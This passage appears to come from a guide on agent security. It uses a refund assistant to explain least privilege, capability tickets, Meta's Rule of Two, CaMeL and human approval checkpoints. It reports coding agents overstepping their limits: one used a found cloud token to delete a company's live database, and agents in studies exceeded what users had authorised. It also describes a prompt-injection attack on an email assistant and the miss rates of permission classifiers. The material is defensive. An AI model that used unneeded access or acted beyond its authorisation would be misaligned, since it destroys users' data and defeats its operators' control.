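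The last step is to have software outside the model decide whether an action is allowed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes access control, which governs what data a system can reach, from action control, which governs, at the moment of action, what the system may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do. For example, an assistant may have permission to read an order and use the refund tool, but the payment software can still refuse a refund that is too large. Such a check can be exact because it does not have to judge text.

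### Least privilege and default denial

These steps apply the principle of least privilege, one of eight design principles for security that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Levchenko was still teaching from the original pages in *Principles* (2017). Least privilege applies to users as well as programs. It mainly limits the damage from an accident or error, but it also shortens investigations, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege.

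Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about conventional programs, but the principle matters even more for agents. A conventional program uses only the privileges its code calls for, so an unnecessary one may go unused for years unless somebody exploits a bug. An agent chooses its actions as it works, so it may use any privilege it has.

Another of their principles, fail-safe defaults, requires the system to refuse everything that nobody has explicitly permitted. The argument for it is that the designers' mistakes are then easier to notice. If the retailer's engineers forget to permit refunds on gift cards, customers will complain within a day. If the engineers instead permit everything except a list of forbidden actions, and forget to forbid refunds to a newly added bank card, no honest customer will ever report it.

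Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder are sceptical of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies apply the principle to AI agents. In their customer support scenario, the agent keeps relying on authorisation decisions made at start-up, which lets an attacker use account functions that should need a fresh check each time.

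The checking software should also be small. Saltzer and Schroeder note that errors that open an unwanted route do not show up in normal use, because normal users do not try such routes. Someone therefore has to find these errors by reading the code, which is practical for a short payment check but not for a language model.

### The confused deputy

Narrow permissions may not prevent harm if a program acts for two parties and mixes up their authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates code, could write debugging output to any file the user named. The engineers also gave the compiler permission to write to its own directory, so that it could keep usage statistics there, but that directory also held the company's billing records. When a user named the billing file as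 the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the records.

The user had no right to access the billing file, and compiling a program did not require it. Hardy explains that the compiler held some authority from the user and some from the company, and had no way to specify which it was using. Checking for the billing file's name would not have solved the problem, because other files in the directory were also sensitive and engineers could add more at any time.

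The refund assistant's first design has the same fault. Suppose a customer asks where order 48213 is going, and the order belongs to a neighbour. The customer has no right to open it, but the assistant can, through the staff account. If the assistant answers, it uses the staff's authority to give the customer the neighbour's address. Telling the model to check who owns each order has the same weakness as having the compiler check file names, and the model may also skip the check.

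Hardy's remedy is a capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use a particular object. The ticket identifies the object and grants the permission, so a program cannot name an object it has no right to use. When a customer logs in, the retailer's software can attach tickets for that customer's orders to the conversation, and the lookup tool can refuse requests for any other order. The model can still choose the wrong order, but only from among that customer's orders.

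ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a company that gives an agent a legitimate task, installing security patches, and broad permission to write files. An insider asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider is not in the group allowed to delete logs. Checking only the agent's permissions would not reveal the problem, so the software also has to check the requester's.

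### Identities, credentials and delegation

The first design also makes it hard to trace who did what. If the payment log records a $180 refund by "support", the assistant or any staff member could have issued it. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that every agent have its own identity and keys, with a registry of approved agents and automatic refusal of any agent or key not in it. IMDA adds that an agent's identity may need to be tied to a person, department or supervising agent accountable for it, and that records should show whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user. A separate identity also lets the retailer switch off the assistant without locking out its staff.

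The agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is finished instead of permanent ones. A thief who copies a 30-minute token can use it for at most 30 minutes. Expiry does not stop the agent itself from misusing the token while it is valid, so credentials also need narrow permissions.

An agent may also pass work to another agent or act for a user, and its authority should only shrink when this happens. IMDA's rule of thumb is that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. The agencies would also forbid agents to change their own privileges, or to delegate without an expiry time and a record of who granted what. In set notation, an agent acting for a user should have

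permissions in use = agent's permissions ∩ user's permissions,

where ∩ means "only what appears in both". The assistant may be able to read orders for all 100,000 conversations a month, but in a given conversation it can read only the orders that the customer could open. If it then asks a translation agent for help with a Polish message, that agent receives the message and no access to orders or payments. When every handover can only remove permissions, the last agent in a long chain can never do more than the first.

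According to IMDA, most authorisation systems have fixed permissions and assume a single user, so they work poorly for agents that serve several people with different rights or create further agents. The retailer avoids most of this problem by issuing a new credential for each conversation, because each conversation is with a single customer.

### Keeping untrusted text away from powerful tools

No known method reliably stops a model from obeying instructions hidden in the text it reads. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) responds with a rule for design. Until somebody solves the problem, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these three properties in one session:

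- it can process untrustworthy input;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant. An attacker sends a spam message with instructions for the assistant to collect the user's private emails and forward them. The attack works only if the assistant has all three properties, so removing any one prevents it. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without access to private data, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after the user has checked the draft.

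Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, it may browse the internet, then permanently disable outside communication before it opens internal systems. Any malicious instructions from the internet remain in the text the model reads, but the agent can no longer send data to the attacker. Since the third property covers changes as well as communication, the agent would also have to lose the ability to change those internal systems.

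The refund assistant has all three properties because it reads customers' messages, opens their orders and pays out money. Meta says that such an agent needs human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Limiting each conversation to one customer's orders largely deals with the second property, because a customer who tricks the assistant can extract only their own data. The assistant can still pay out money, and payment software can check the order, the amount and the destination, but not whether a lamp arrived broken. The retailer therefore only partly satisfies the rule and has to limit how much it can lose.

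CaMeL, a design from 2025, separates untrusted text from powerful tools within a single task. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and extracts values such as a date or an amount. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks each tool call against rules about which values it may use. Injected text can still produce a wrong value, but it cannot add a step to the plan. The design is less flexible because a plan written before either model has read the material cannot easily handle a request such as "do whatever this email asks".

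CaMeL assumes that the person making the request is trustworthy, but the retailer's customer may be the attacker. The retailer can still borrow the idea by writing the plan itself, with steps to find the order, check the return period, calculate the amount and request the refund. The model then only has to identify the order and the problem with it, and enter both in a fixed format. A customer could still lie about the lamp, but couldn't make the system issue a kind of payment that isn't in the plan.

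Meta describes its rule as a supplement to least privilege. It warns that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, which can cause serious damage even when the agent reads nothing malicious.

### The redesigned refund assistant

The new design, with invented figures, combines these measures.

| | First design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Account shared with staff | Its own identity |
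| Credential | Permanent | One per conversation, valid for 30 minutes |
| Orders it can read | Any customer's | The logged-in customer's, from the past 90 days |
| Delivery addresses | Can change any | No tool |
| Size of refunds | No limit | $50 in total on one order |
| Number of refunds | No limit | 200 a day over all conversations |
| Destination of refunds | Any the account allows | The card that paid for the order |
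| Any other action | Whatever the account allows | Refused |
| Place of the limits | The prompt | The order and payment software |

The assistant can pay out at most 200 × $50 = $10,000 in one day, whatever the model writes. The retailer's bounded claim becomes "The assistant cannot refund more than $50 on one order or more than $10,000 in one day". This daily limit is half the one in the earlier version.

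The actual loss should be far smaller, because the retailer will owe most of the 200 refunds. The limit matters when something goes wrong. In the earlier example of a trick that spreads online, fraudsters would obtain 4,500 refunds a month. At $50 each instead of $200, these would cost at most $225,000 instead of $900,000. The possible loss also grows each day until somebody notices the fault, so one that runs through a three-day weekend could cost $30,000.

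### What the $10,000 limit assumes and omits

The limit holds only if the same check covers every way the assistant can pay out money. Vouchers, replacement goods and goodwill credits also have a cash value, so they would need their own limits if the assistant could issue them. The $50 limit must apply to the whole order, because if it applied to each request, four requests would refund a $200 order in full.

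The retailer also has to keep the count in one place. If it ran the payment check on ten servers and each kept its own count, the assistant could issue 2,000 refunds a day, worth up to $100,000. The count should cover the previous 24 hours, because if it returned to zero at midnight, the assistant could issue 200 refunds just before and 200 just after, and pay out $20,000 within minutes. The team has to test these assumptions before and after release, because an engineer can break any of them with a small change.

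Even a perfect limit covers only the money that the assistant pays out. Claims about bad advice and wrongly refused refunds still have to be based on measurement, and data leaks need a separate limit. The assistant can disclose only the logged-in customer's orders, but a thief who logs in with that customer's stolen password can still see them.

Steps that are each permitted can also cause harm in combination. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents may combine tools or actions in sequences that nobody anticipated, and people can do the same. A fraudster could open 50 accounts, buy a $50 item with each and report every one as broken. Each refund would be within the rules, but together they would cost $2,500. A group of fraudsters could also use up all 200 refunds by mid-morning, leaving honest customers to wait for staff. A limit for each household or payment card would make both harder,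 but no list of limits will cover every combination.

### Two agents with too much access

The best-documented recent failure of this kind involved no attacker. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* gives the account of the founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it hit a credential mismatch. It found a token for Railway, the company's cloud provider, and used it to delete a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the latest backups, which were on the same volume. At first, Crane believed that three months of bookings were lost.

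PocketOS had given the agent explicit written safety rules. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. This account, which Crane called a confession, is generated text and weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The incident is better evidence that written rules do not limit what an agent with a powerful token can do.

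Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway offered four levels of access, and the token had the broadest, which covers everything in a customer's account. A narrower token could have been restricted to one project or to one environment within it. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave the token more access than the work needed. Railway's dashboard already let customers undo a deletion for 48 hours, but the agent called an older programming interface that deleted the volume immediately. Complete mediation is meant to prevent this failure, in which a safeguard covers one route but not another.

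Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. Railway's *Undoable deletes* (2026) announced that deletions through the programming interface can now also be undone for 48 hours. Crane and Railway each had reason to blame the other, so their agreement on the main facts makes those facts more credible. The agent found a token that it did not need for its task, and no safeguard stopped it from using that token to delete the live data.

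The facts of an earlier outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, are less certain. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* cites a Financial Times report, based on accounts from four unnamed people, that a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025 involved Amazon's coding agent, Kiro. The agent had reportedly decided to "delete and re-create the environment", according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

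Amazon rejects this account. It attributes the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service that helps customers track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and Amazon says no customers contacted it about the interruption. Amazon also said the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected", according to The Decoder. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* quotes a statement in which an Amazon spokesperson said that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it takes any action.

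The two versions differ on how much the agent contributed, and nobody outside Amazon can settle that without its internal report. But Amazon itself says that somebody had too much access. If the reported deletion took place, a role without permission to delete the environment would have prevented it, whoever or whatever made the decision. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, an example of what Saltzer and Schroeder call separation of privilege. Access requires two people to agree, so one person's mistake is not enough to grant it.

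### Which tasks to allow at all

Governments disagree about how far such measures justify using agents. ASD's ACSC and its partners, the cyber security agencies of the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance, argue for keeping agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks because agents inherit the weaknesses of language models, each tool or data source gives attackers another way in, and methods for testing agents are still immature. Agents may also behave differently during evaluation. Until practices and standards improve, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. They also suggest considering simpler tools for repetitive tasks.

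Singapore sets no such general limit. IMDA expects some risk to remain after every precaution and leaves each organisation to decide whether that risk is tolerable. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, MDDI, the country's digital ministry, describes the approach as putting guardrails in place while leaving space for innovation. IMDA revised the framework in May 2026 in response to industry comments. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the revision kept the four areas and added new practices and case studies.

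In practice, the two sides disagree less than they appear to. The Five Eyes agencies also give advice on high-impact actions, such as requiring human approval before an agent deletes critical records, so they evidently expect some organisations to go further than they recommend. Both sides also want narrow permissions, separate identities and a gradual increase in autonomy. They differ mainly on who should decide when the remaining risk is acceptable. The agencies' caution makes sense for some of their intended readers, such as government bodies and critical infrastructure operators, where a failure could harm many people who never agreed to the risk. It is harder to justify for a shop that knows the most it could lose in a day and can afford that loss.

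Even the new refund assistant does not meet the Five Eyes standard, because it reads names, addresses and purchases, which are sensitive data. The agencies also suggest a simpler solution. Conventional software now sets nearly all the limits, so a web form could handle many refunds without a language model. The retailer needs the model only for customers who explain their problem in their own words, and it should check how many customers do this before it accepts the extra risk.

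### Whether a limited agent is still useful

People build agents to handle tasks that nobody has specified in advance, and narrow permissions can defeat this purpose. Hardy saw a similar problem at Tymshare, where engineers who tightened the rules on which files a program could open always broke other programs that had a legitimate need for access. By the time he last wrote the rules out, they contained 14 "and"s and "or"s. His solution was to attach permissions to particular objects instead of adding more rules, and he reports that systems built this way were usually smaller. This suggests that badly organised permissions cause some of the inconvenience, though Hardy is not a neutral source because he worked for a company that sold such a system.

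The retailer can calculate how much the limits reduce the assistant's usefulness. It normally pays about 333 refunds a day. Suppose that 80% of these are for $50 or less, with an average of $20 (both figures are invented). Then 267 refunds a day are small enough for the assistant. The limits let it pay 200 of them, and staff handle the remaining 133 of the day's refunds. At five minutes each, these take 11 hours of work a day, compared with 28 hours if staff handled every refund, so the assistant still saves 17 hours a day.

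The retailer could leave staff with less work by capping the daily total at $10,000 and dropping the limit on the number of refunds. The assistant could then pay all 267 small refunds, which come to about $5,300, and staff would have only 67 left to handle. The largest possible loss would be the same, but fraudsters could make many more small claims before the cap stopped them. The retailer therefore starts with 200 refunds a day and can relax that limit once it has evidence from live use, in line with the Five Eyes agencies' advice to increase an agent's independence gradually.

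The objection is stronger for agents with open-ended work. A coding agent may need to delete files, and nobody can list in advance which ones. Meta admits that its rule does not fit some sought-after uses well, such as background tasks that human approval would disrupt. Making actions reversible, as Railway did with deletions, can help in these cases. The retailer could similarly hold each refund for a day so that staff could cancel a suspicious batch. That works only for actions that can wait, and it does not help with private data, because nobody can reverse the disclosure once a stranger has read the data.

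## Requiring human approval for high-stakes actions

The payment software can block a refund that is too large, but it cannot check whether a lamp arrived broken, which a person can often do by looking at the customer's photo. This is the main argument for making some actions wait for human approval. If the assistant proposes a wrong refund, the retailer loses money only if the reviewer also misses the error.

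Approval also lets an agent help with work that would be too risky for it to do alone. In the new design, the assistant can refund up to $50 on an order, and staff handle larger refunds. Suppose that 450 refunds a month are for more than $100 and that these take staff the longest. The retailer wants the assistant to prepare them by finding the order, collecting the photo and working out the amount. A member of staff then approves or refuses each one, and the payment software blocks any that haven't been approved. The bounded claim becomes "Without a person's approval, the assistant cannot refund more than $50 on one order or more than $10,000 in one day". The approval condition weakens the claim, because software cannot guarantee that the person reviews each refund carefully.

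### What a reviewer needs

Suppose that an agent proposes N actions, that a share e of them are wrong, and that the reviewer catches a share d of the wrong ones. The number of wrong actions that go ahead is then

N × e × (1 − d).

If the reviewer approves everything, d is zero, and the checkpoint adds a delay and a signature but no safety. A high d depends on four conditions:

- the reviewer sees the action that the software will carry out, and not only the agent's description of it;
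- the reviewer understands the action well enough to recognise a wrong one;
- the reviewer has time to check and authority to refuse;
- requests are rare enough for the reviewer to pay attention to each.

The retailer could easily fail on any of these. If the screen displays only the assistant's summary, the reviewer cannot see that the photo shows a different lamp. A new employee may not know that the policy excludes clearance items. If managers count closed cases per hour, staff who have the authority to refuse also have a reason not to. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, governance specialists stress that overseers need enough AI literacy, training and authority, and warn against treating oversight as a catch-all.

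### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In flight-simulator experiments in the 1990s, people with an automated aid missed more of the events that the aid failed to report than people with only ordinary instruments did. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice when the instruments contradicted it.

People trust accurate systems more, and the more they trust a system, the less likely they are to notice its failures. Reviewers may therefore supervise a more accurate assistant less well. Suppose the retailer reduces the share of proposals that are wrong from 10% to 2%, and reviewers then catch 20% of the wrong ones instead of 50%. Fewer wrong refunds still go ahead, about 7 a month instead of 22. But reviewers now catch only about 2 a month instead of 22, so the checkpoint adds very little.

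Approval fatigue resembles the loss of attention people show when watching for rare events. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer on a clock-like dial for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. A refund reviewer also gets little reward for paying attention. If 2% of proposed refunds are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything unread will be right 98% of the time and will seldom hear about the errors, because customers rarely complain about being refunded too much.

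Sending reviewers fewer requests reduces fatigue, but automation bias can affect even their first decision of the day. Reducing that bias requires giving reviewers evidence that does not come from the agent.

### Anthropic's test of human reviewers

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands and change files on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user for permission before such actions, while in auto mode a classifier decides. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives evidence on how well people review what the agent proposes to do. It reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented.

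The 97% approval rate does not prove that users were careless. If 97% of the commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%, and Anthropic accepts that most were probably safe and routine. Users may also reject a plan because they want something else, not because it is dangerous. The evidence that users found the prompts a nuisance is clearer. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point switched off ordinary prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

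The company also ran an experiment through a research firm, which recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

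Human review would have added almost nothing to the classifier in this experiment. Of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, testers blocked six.

The artificial setting is a bigger concern than the number of testers, which was large enough that sampling error alone would put their true rate between about 12% and 16%. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, though people under evaluation may also take more care than usual. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. It also does not report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

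Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells the agent, which is more useful if it can work for hours without interruption. It published the figures while announcing that auto mode would become the default on several plans, and it reports that business users who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes. The gap between 143 and 937 is too large for small flaws in the study to explain, but the exact rates may not hold for other reviewers or other kinds of action.

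Among real-world sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work, and because a model graded the harm.

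The software developer Simon Willison, who writes about the security of coding agents, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps clearly does not make them behave safely. But Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He is more doubtful about prompt injection. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempted attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, but Willison wants more independent confirmation. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

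### Why the classifier's results vary so much

Anthropic had previously published a higher miss rate for the classifier. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions that the agent had attempted in employees' real sessions. With only 52 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also omitted dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because it included only those that an employee refused or somebody flagged later.

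Anthropic says the classifier has two stages. A fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions in ordinary traffic. A slower stage then rechecks the flagged actions, which reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4% but let more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

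An independent stress test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), focused on such misunderstandings. It used 128 requests whose purpose was clear but whose limits were not. For example, a user asks the agent to cancel some old computing jobs, but colleagues have jobs with similar names. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, or 81%.

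This is partly because auto mode allows some routine kinds of action without consulting the classifier. But the classifier also missed 64 of the 91 unauthorised actions it did examine (70%), and it blocked 32% of the authorised actions it examined. Auto mode raised the share of tasks completed safely to only 32.8%, from 29.7% for the same agent with no permission check.

Ji and colleagues say their result does not contradict the 17%, because the workload is different. A command that wipes a disk looks dangerous whoever runs it, but cancelling a job is an ordinary command that does harm only if the job belongs to somebody else. The classifier often lacks the information to tell whose job it is. The researchers also deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so their requests contain far more hard cases than normal work does.

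The stress test covered only one model and four kinds of simulated task. Another model judged whether each action was authorised, and a person agreed with it in 44 of 50 sampled cases. Ji and colleagues did not test human reviewers on the 128 requests, so people might have done better or worse than the classifier. The results describe the system as it was in April 2026. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the environment it protects, which reduced the miss rate from 12% to 7% on synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research.

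The classifier caught 89%, 83% or 19% of bad actions, depending on which kind the testers chose. The retailer's wrong refunds look more like the ambiguous cases, because a $120 refund for a lamp is an ordinary transaction that is wrong only if the lamp wasn't broken.

### What these rates would mean for refunds

If 2% of the 450 large refunds are wrong (another invented figure), the assistant proposes nine wrong refunds a month. No study has measured how well people or classifiers detect wrong refunds, so the detection rates in this table come from the coding tests and are only illustrative.

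| Who checks, and where the rate comes from | Detection rate | Wrong refunds caught (of 9) | Wrong refunds paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person, from Anthropic's experiment | 13.6% | about 1 | about 8 |
| A classifier, from the same experiment | 89% | about 8 | about 1 |
| A classifier, from the stress test | 19% | about 2 | about 7 |

A classifier may wrongly stop some of the other 441 refunds, which are correct. It would stop about 2 a month at the 0.4% rate from Anthropic's ordinary traffic, or about 141 at the 32% rate from the stress test.

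If the nine wrong refunds average $120, they cost the retailer $1,080 a month. A reviewer saves about $120 for each one caught, but spends 15 hours reading 450 requests at two minutes each. On these figures, the checkpoint costs more than it saves in ordinary months. It is easier to justify as a protection against fraud. A payment limit high enough for legitimate large refunds would also let a fraudster with a working trick take large sums repeatedly, whereas a reviewer may notice that the same story keeps recurring.

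The retailer can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by occasionally adding requests it knows to be wrong, with payment disabled. Until it does this, it cannot assume that the checkpoint catches most errors.

### Which actions should wait

The retailer can use its ranking of actions by harm and reversibility to identify those that may need human approval. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies recommend requiring approval where an error would have serious consequences, such as before a system reset. They also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

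According to the same guidance, the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. An agent that misunderstands an action may also misjudge its risk. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, found that agents often do not ask when they should. They gave coding agents 2,208 variants of instructions for 69 maintenance tasks, many of them unclear about what to change or how far to go. The agents could ask for clarification, but in 56–68% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the agent and model, they changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required. They were barely less likely to act when the wording pointed to a shared or live system. An instruction in the prompt to "ask if unsure" is therefore a poor substitute for a checkpoint in the payment software.

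The material an agent works on should not be able to relax the approval rules either. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), if a project's own settings files contain a setting that would switch off ordinary permission prompts, Claude Code starts in manual mode instead.

Some designers want to vary how often a system asks for approval depending on the user. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that asks less often when its user usually approves. For a simulated user who had approved 95% of past requests, the agent stopped asking for approval of low-risk plans. Signs of high risk, such as changes to security-sensitive files, still triggered a check. This is compatible with the agencies' rule as long as people set the fixed checks. But a user may approve 95% of requests because they no longer read them, and the agent would then ask less often even though the user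 isn't checking carefully.

Requiring approval too often can make reviewers miss more of the important errors. Suppose the retailer required approval for all 10,000 refunds a month and the detection rate fell from 17% to 5%, as it did over long sessions in Anthropic's experiment. If 2% of refunds were wrong, reviewers would catch about 10 of the 200 errors each month, but fewer than one of the nine errors in large refunds, instead of one or two. The payment limits already cap the damage from small refunds, so the retailer requires approval only for the 450 large ones, about 15 a day.

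### What the reviewer sees and approves

A reviewer can approve single steps or a whole plan. To prepare a refund, the assistant may look up an order, open a photo, check the policy and calculate an amount. Each step gives the reviewer little to judge, so it makes more sense to ask once about the complete proposal. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans and 3% of single actions, which suggests that people engage more with plans, although they may reject a plan simply as a matter of taste.

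An agent may depart from its plan after a person has approved it. The retailer's approval therefore covers a particular order, amount and card, and the payment software rejects any request that differs. An agent with longer and less predictable tasks might need approval for the plan and again for each irreversible step.

An approval request should show evidence from the retailer's own records, because a well-written explanation can persuade a reviewer to approve a mistake. For the same reason, Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from its classifier's input. It found that including the agent's messages and tool results made the classifier worse at catching actions that users had not authorised.

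Showing an approver what an action would do may help more than showing the request. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested an automated approver that received a short report of a command's effects, produced by running it in an isolated copy of the system. In one case, a user requested a database update without knowing that it also deleted three tables. The command was exactly what the user had asked for, and Claude Code's auto mode allowed it. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough reason to block the update. The typical report was under 1 kilobyte, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the full record, and the approver took about as long to decide with a report as without one. The approver in these tests was a model, but a short account of the effects would probably help people too.

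For a refund, the reviewer's screen could show the order, the photo, the relevant policy clause, the customer's previous refunds, and the amount and destination card taken from the payment request. To reduce automation bias, the screen could hide the assistant's choice of policy clause until the reviewer has chosen one.

### Timeouts, second reviewers and proof of approval

If nobody answers an approval request, the action should not go ahead. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default. When Claude Code's classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns control to the user. If the agent cannot ask anybody, the software ends the process.

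Waiting also hurts the retailer's customers, because 441 of the 450 proposed refunds are correct. If a request goes unanswered for one working day, the retailer passes it to another reviewer and tells the customer about the delay. It doesn't approve unanswered requests automatically, because a fraudster could then get a refund by applying just before a holiday, when reviewers may be away. Approvals also need to expire, since staff may refund the order another way before the assistant uses the approval.

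A second reviewer helps if the two check independently. Two people who each catch 13.6% of errors would together catch 1 − 0.864² = 25%, or about two of the nine wrong refunds, and two who each catch 60% would together catch 84%. But two colleagues have had the same training and may miss the same errors, and each may rely on the other to be careful. The second reviewer should at least decide before seeing the first one's answer. ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest requiring approval by several agents for moderate risks, and by a person as well for high ones. The retailer could reserve second reviewers for its most expensive orders.

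The payment software also has to know that a person approved the refund. A message in the conversation is not proof, because the model could write "approved by Anna" or copy it from a customer's claim. The Five Eyes agencies recommend cryptographic signing of authorised commands. For the retailer, this could work as follows:

1. The payment software shows the reviewer the order, amount and destination card.
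2. The reviewer approves with a secret key on a device that the assistant cannot access.
3. The key produces a signature that is valid only for those details and only for a limited time.
4. The payment software checks the signature, pays once, and records who approved.

If someone changes the amount from $120 to $1,200, the signature no longer matches. The record also makes a named person accountable for the decision, but it proves only that somebody used Anna's key, not that she looked at the photo.

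### What European law requires

Human oversight will be a legal duty for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, detect anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, so the Article does not require a person to approve every action.

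Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Before anyone acts on an identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm it. In law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, EU or national law can waive this requirement where it would be disproportionate.

These duties do not apply yet. Under the amending regulation, they start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that existing EU safety law covers, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. The refund assistant is probably not high-risk under the Act, so the retailer's checkpoint would be voluntary.

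Article 14 mentions automation bias but requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of it, and it sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. A provider could warn every reviewer about the bias and still have a checkpoint that catches almost no errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess whether oversight is effective. It also notes that Argentina, Bahrain, South Africa and Uganda already enforce similar but less specific rules. It is difficult to prove that a reviewer relied too much on a machine when nobody knows what the right decision was. A tester who plants errors knows the right answers in advance, so planted errors would make a better compliance test than a training certificate.

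### Whether a person must always be involved

At a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, US officials disagreed about requiring human approval. MeriTalk (2026), a news site that covers government technology, reports that Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, questioned whether agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He would rather have AI tools do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring.

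The disagreement depends partly on whether "in the loop" means approving every action, approving only the dangerous ones, or watching the system and being able to stop it. Approving every action becomes impractical as volume grows. If each of the refund assistant's 100,000 monthly conversations involved ten tool calls, and a person spent ten seconds approving each call (the ten calls and ten seconds are invented figures), approval would take about 2,800 hours a month, the work of 17 or 18 full-time staff. Anthropic's experiment suggests that these reviewers would soon miss most of the dangerous calls. Rojas therefore has the better argument about constant approval.

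A classifier should not necessarily make the most serious decisions. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems personally, and it earlier said that auto mode does not replace careful human review of such systems. On shared or live systems, where the stakes were higher, the classifier in the stress test wrongly blocked 35% of authorised actions, compared with 9% elsewhere, and still missed 75% of unauthorised ones. Ji and colleagues suggest that in such cases the software could ask for confirmation instead of refusing.

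The retailer therefore needs people to approve its 15 large refunds a day, while the payment software limits the small ones. Somebody also has to be able to stop the assistant. At the Washington event, Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal argued that employees responsible for an agent need a "kill switch". The retailer gives one to its support manager, who can use it in time only if monitoring reveals the problem early.

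## Testing the limits, releasing in stages and monitoring

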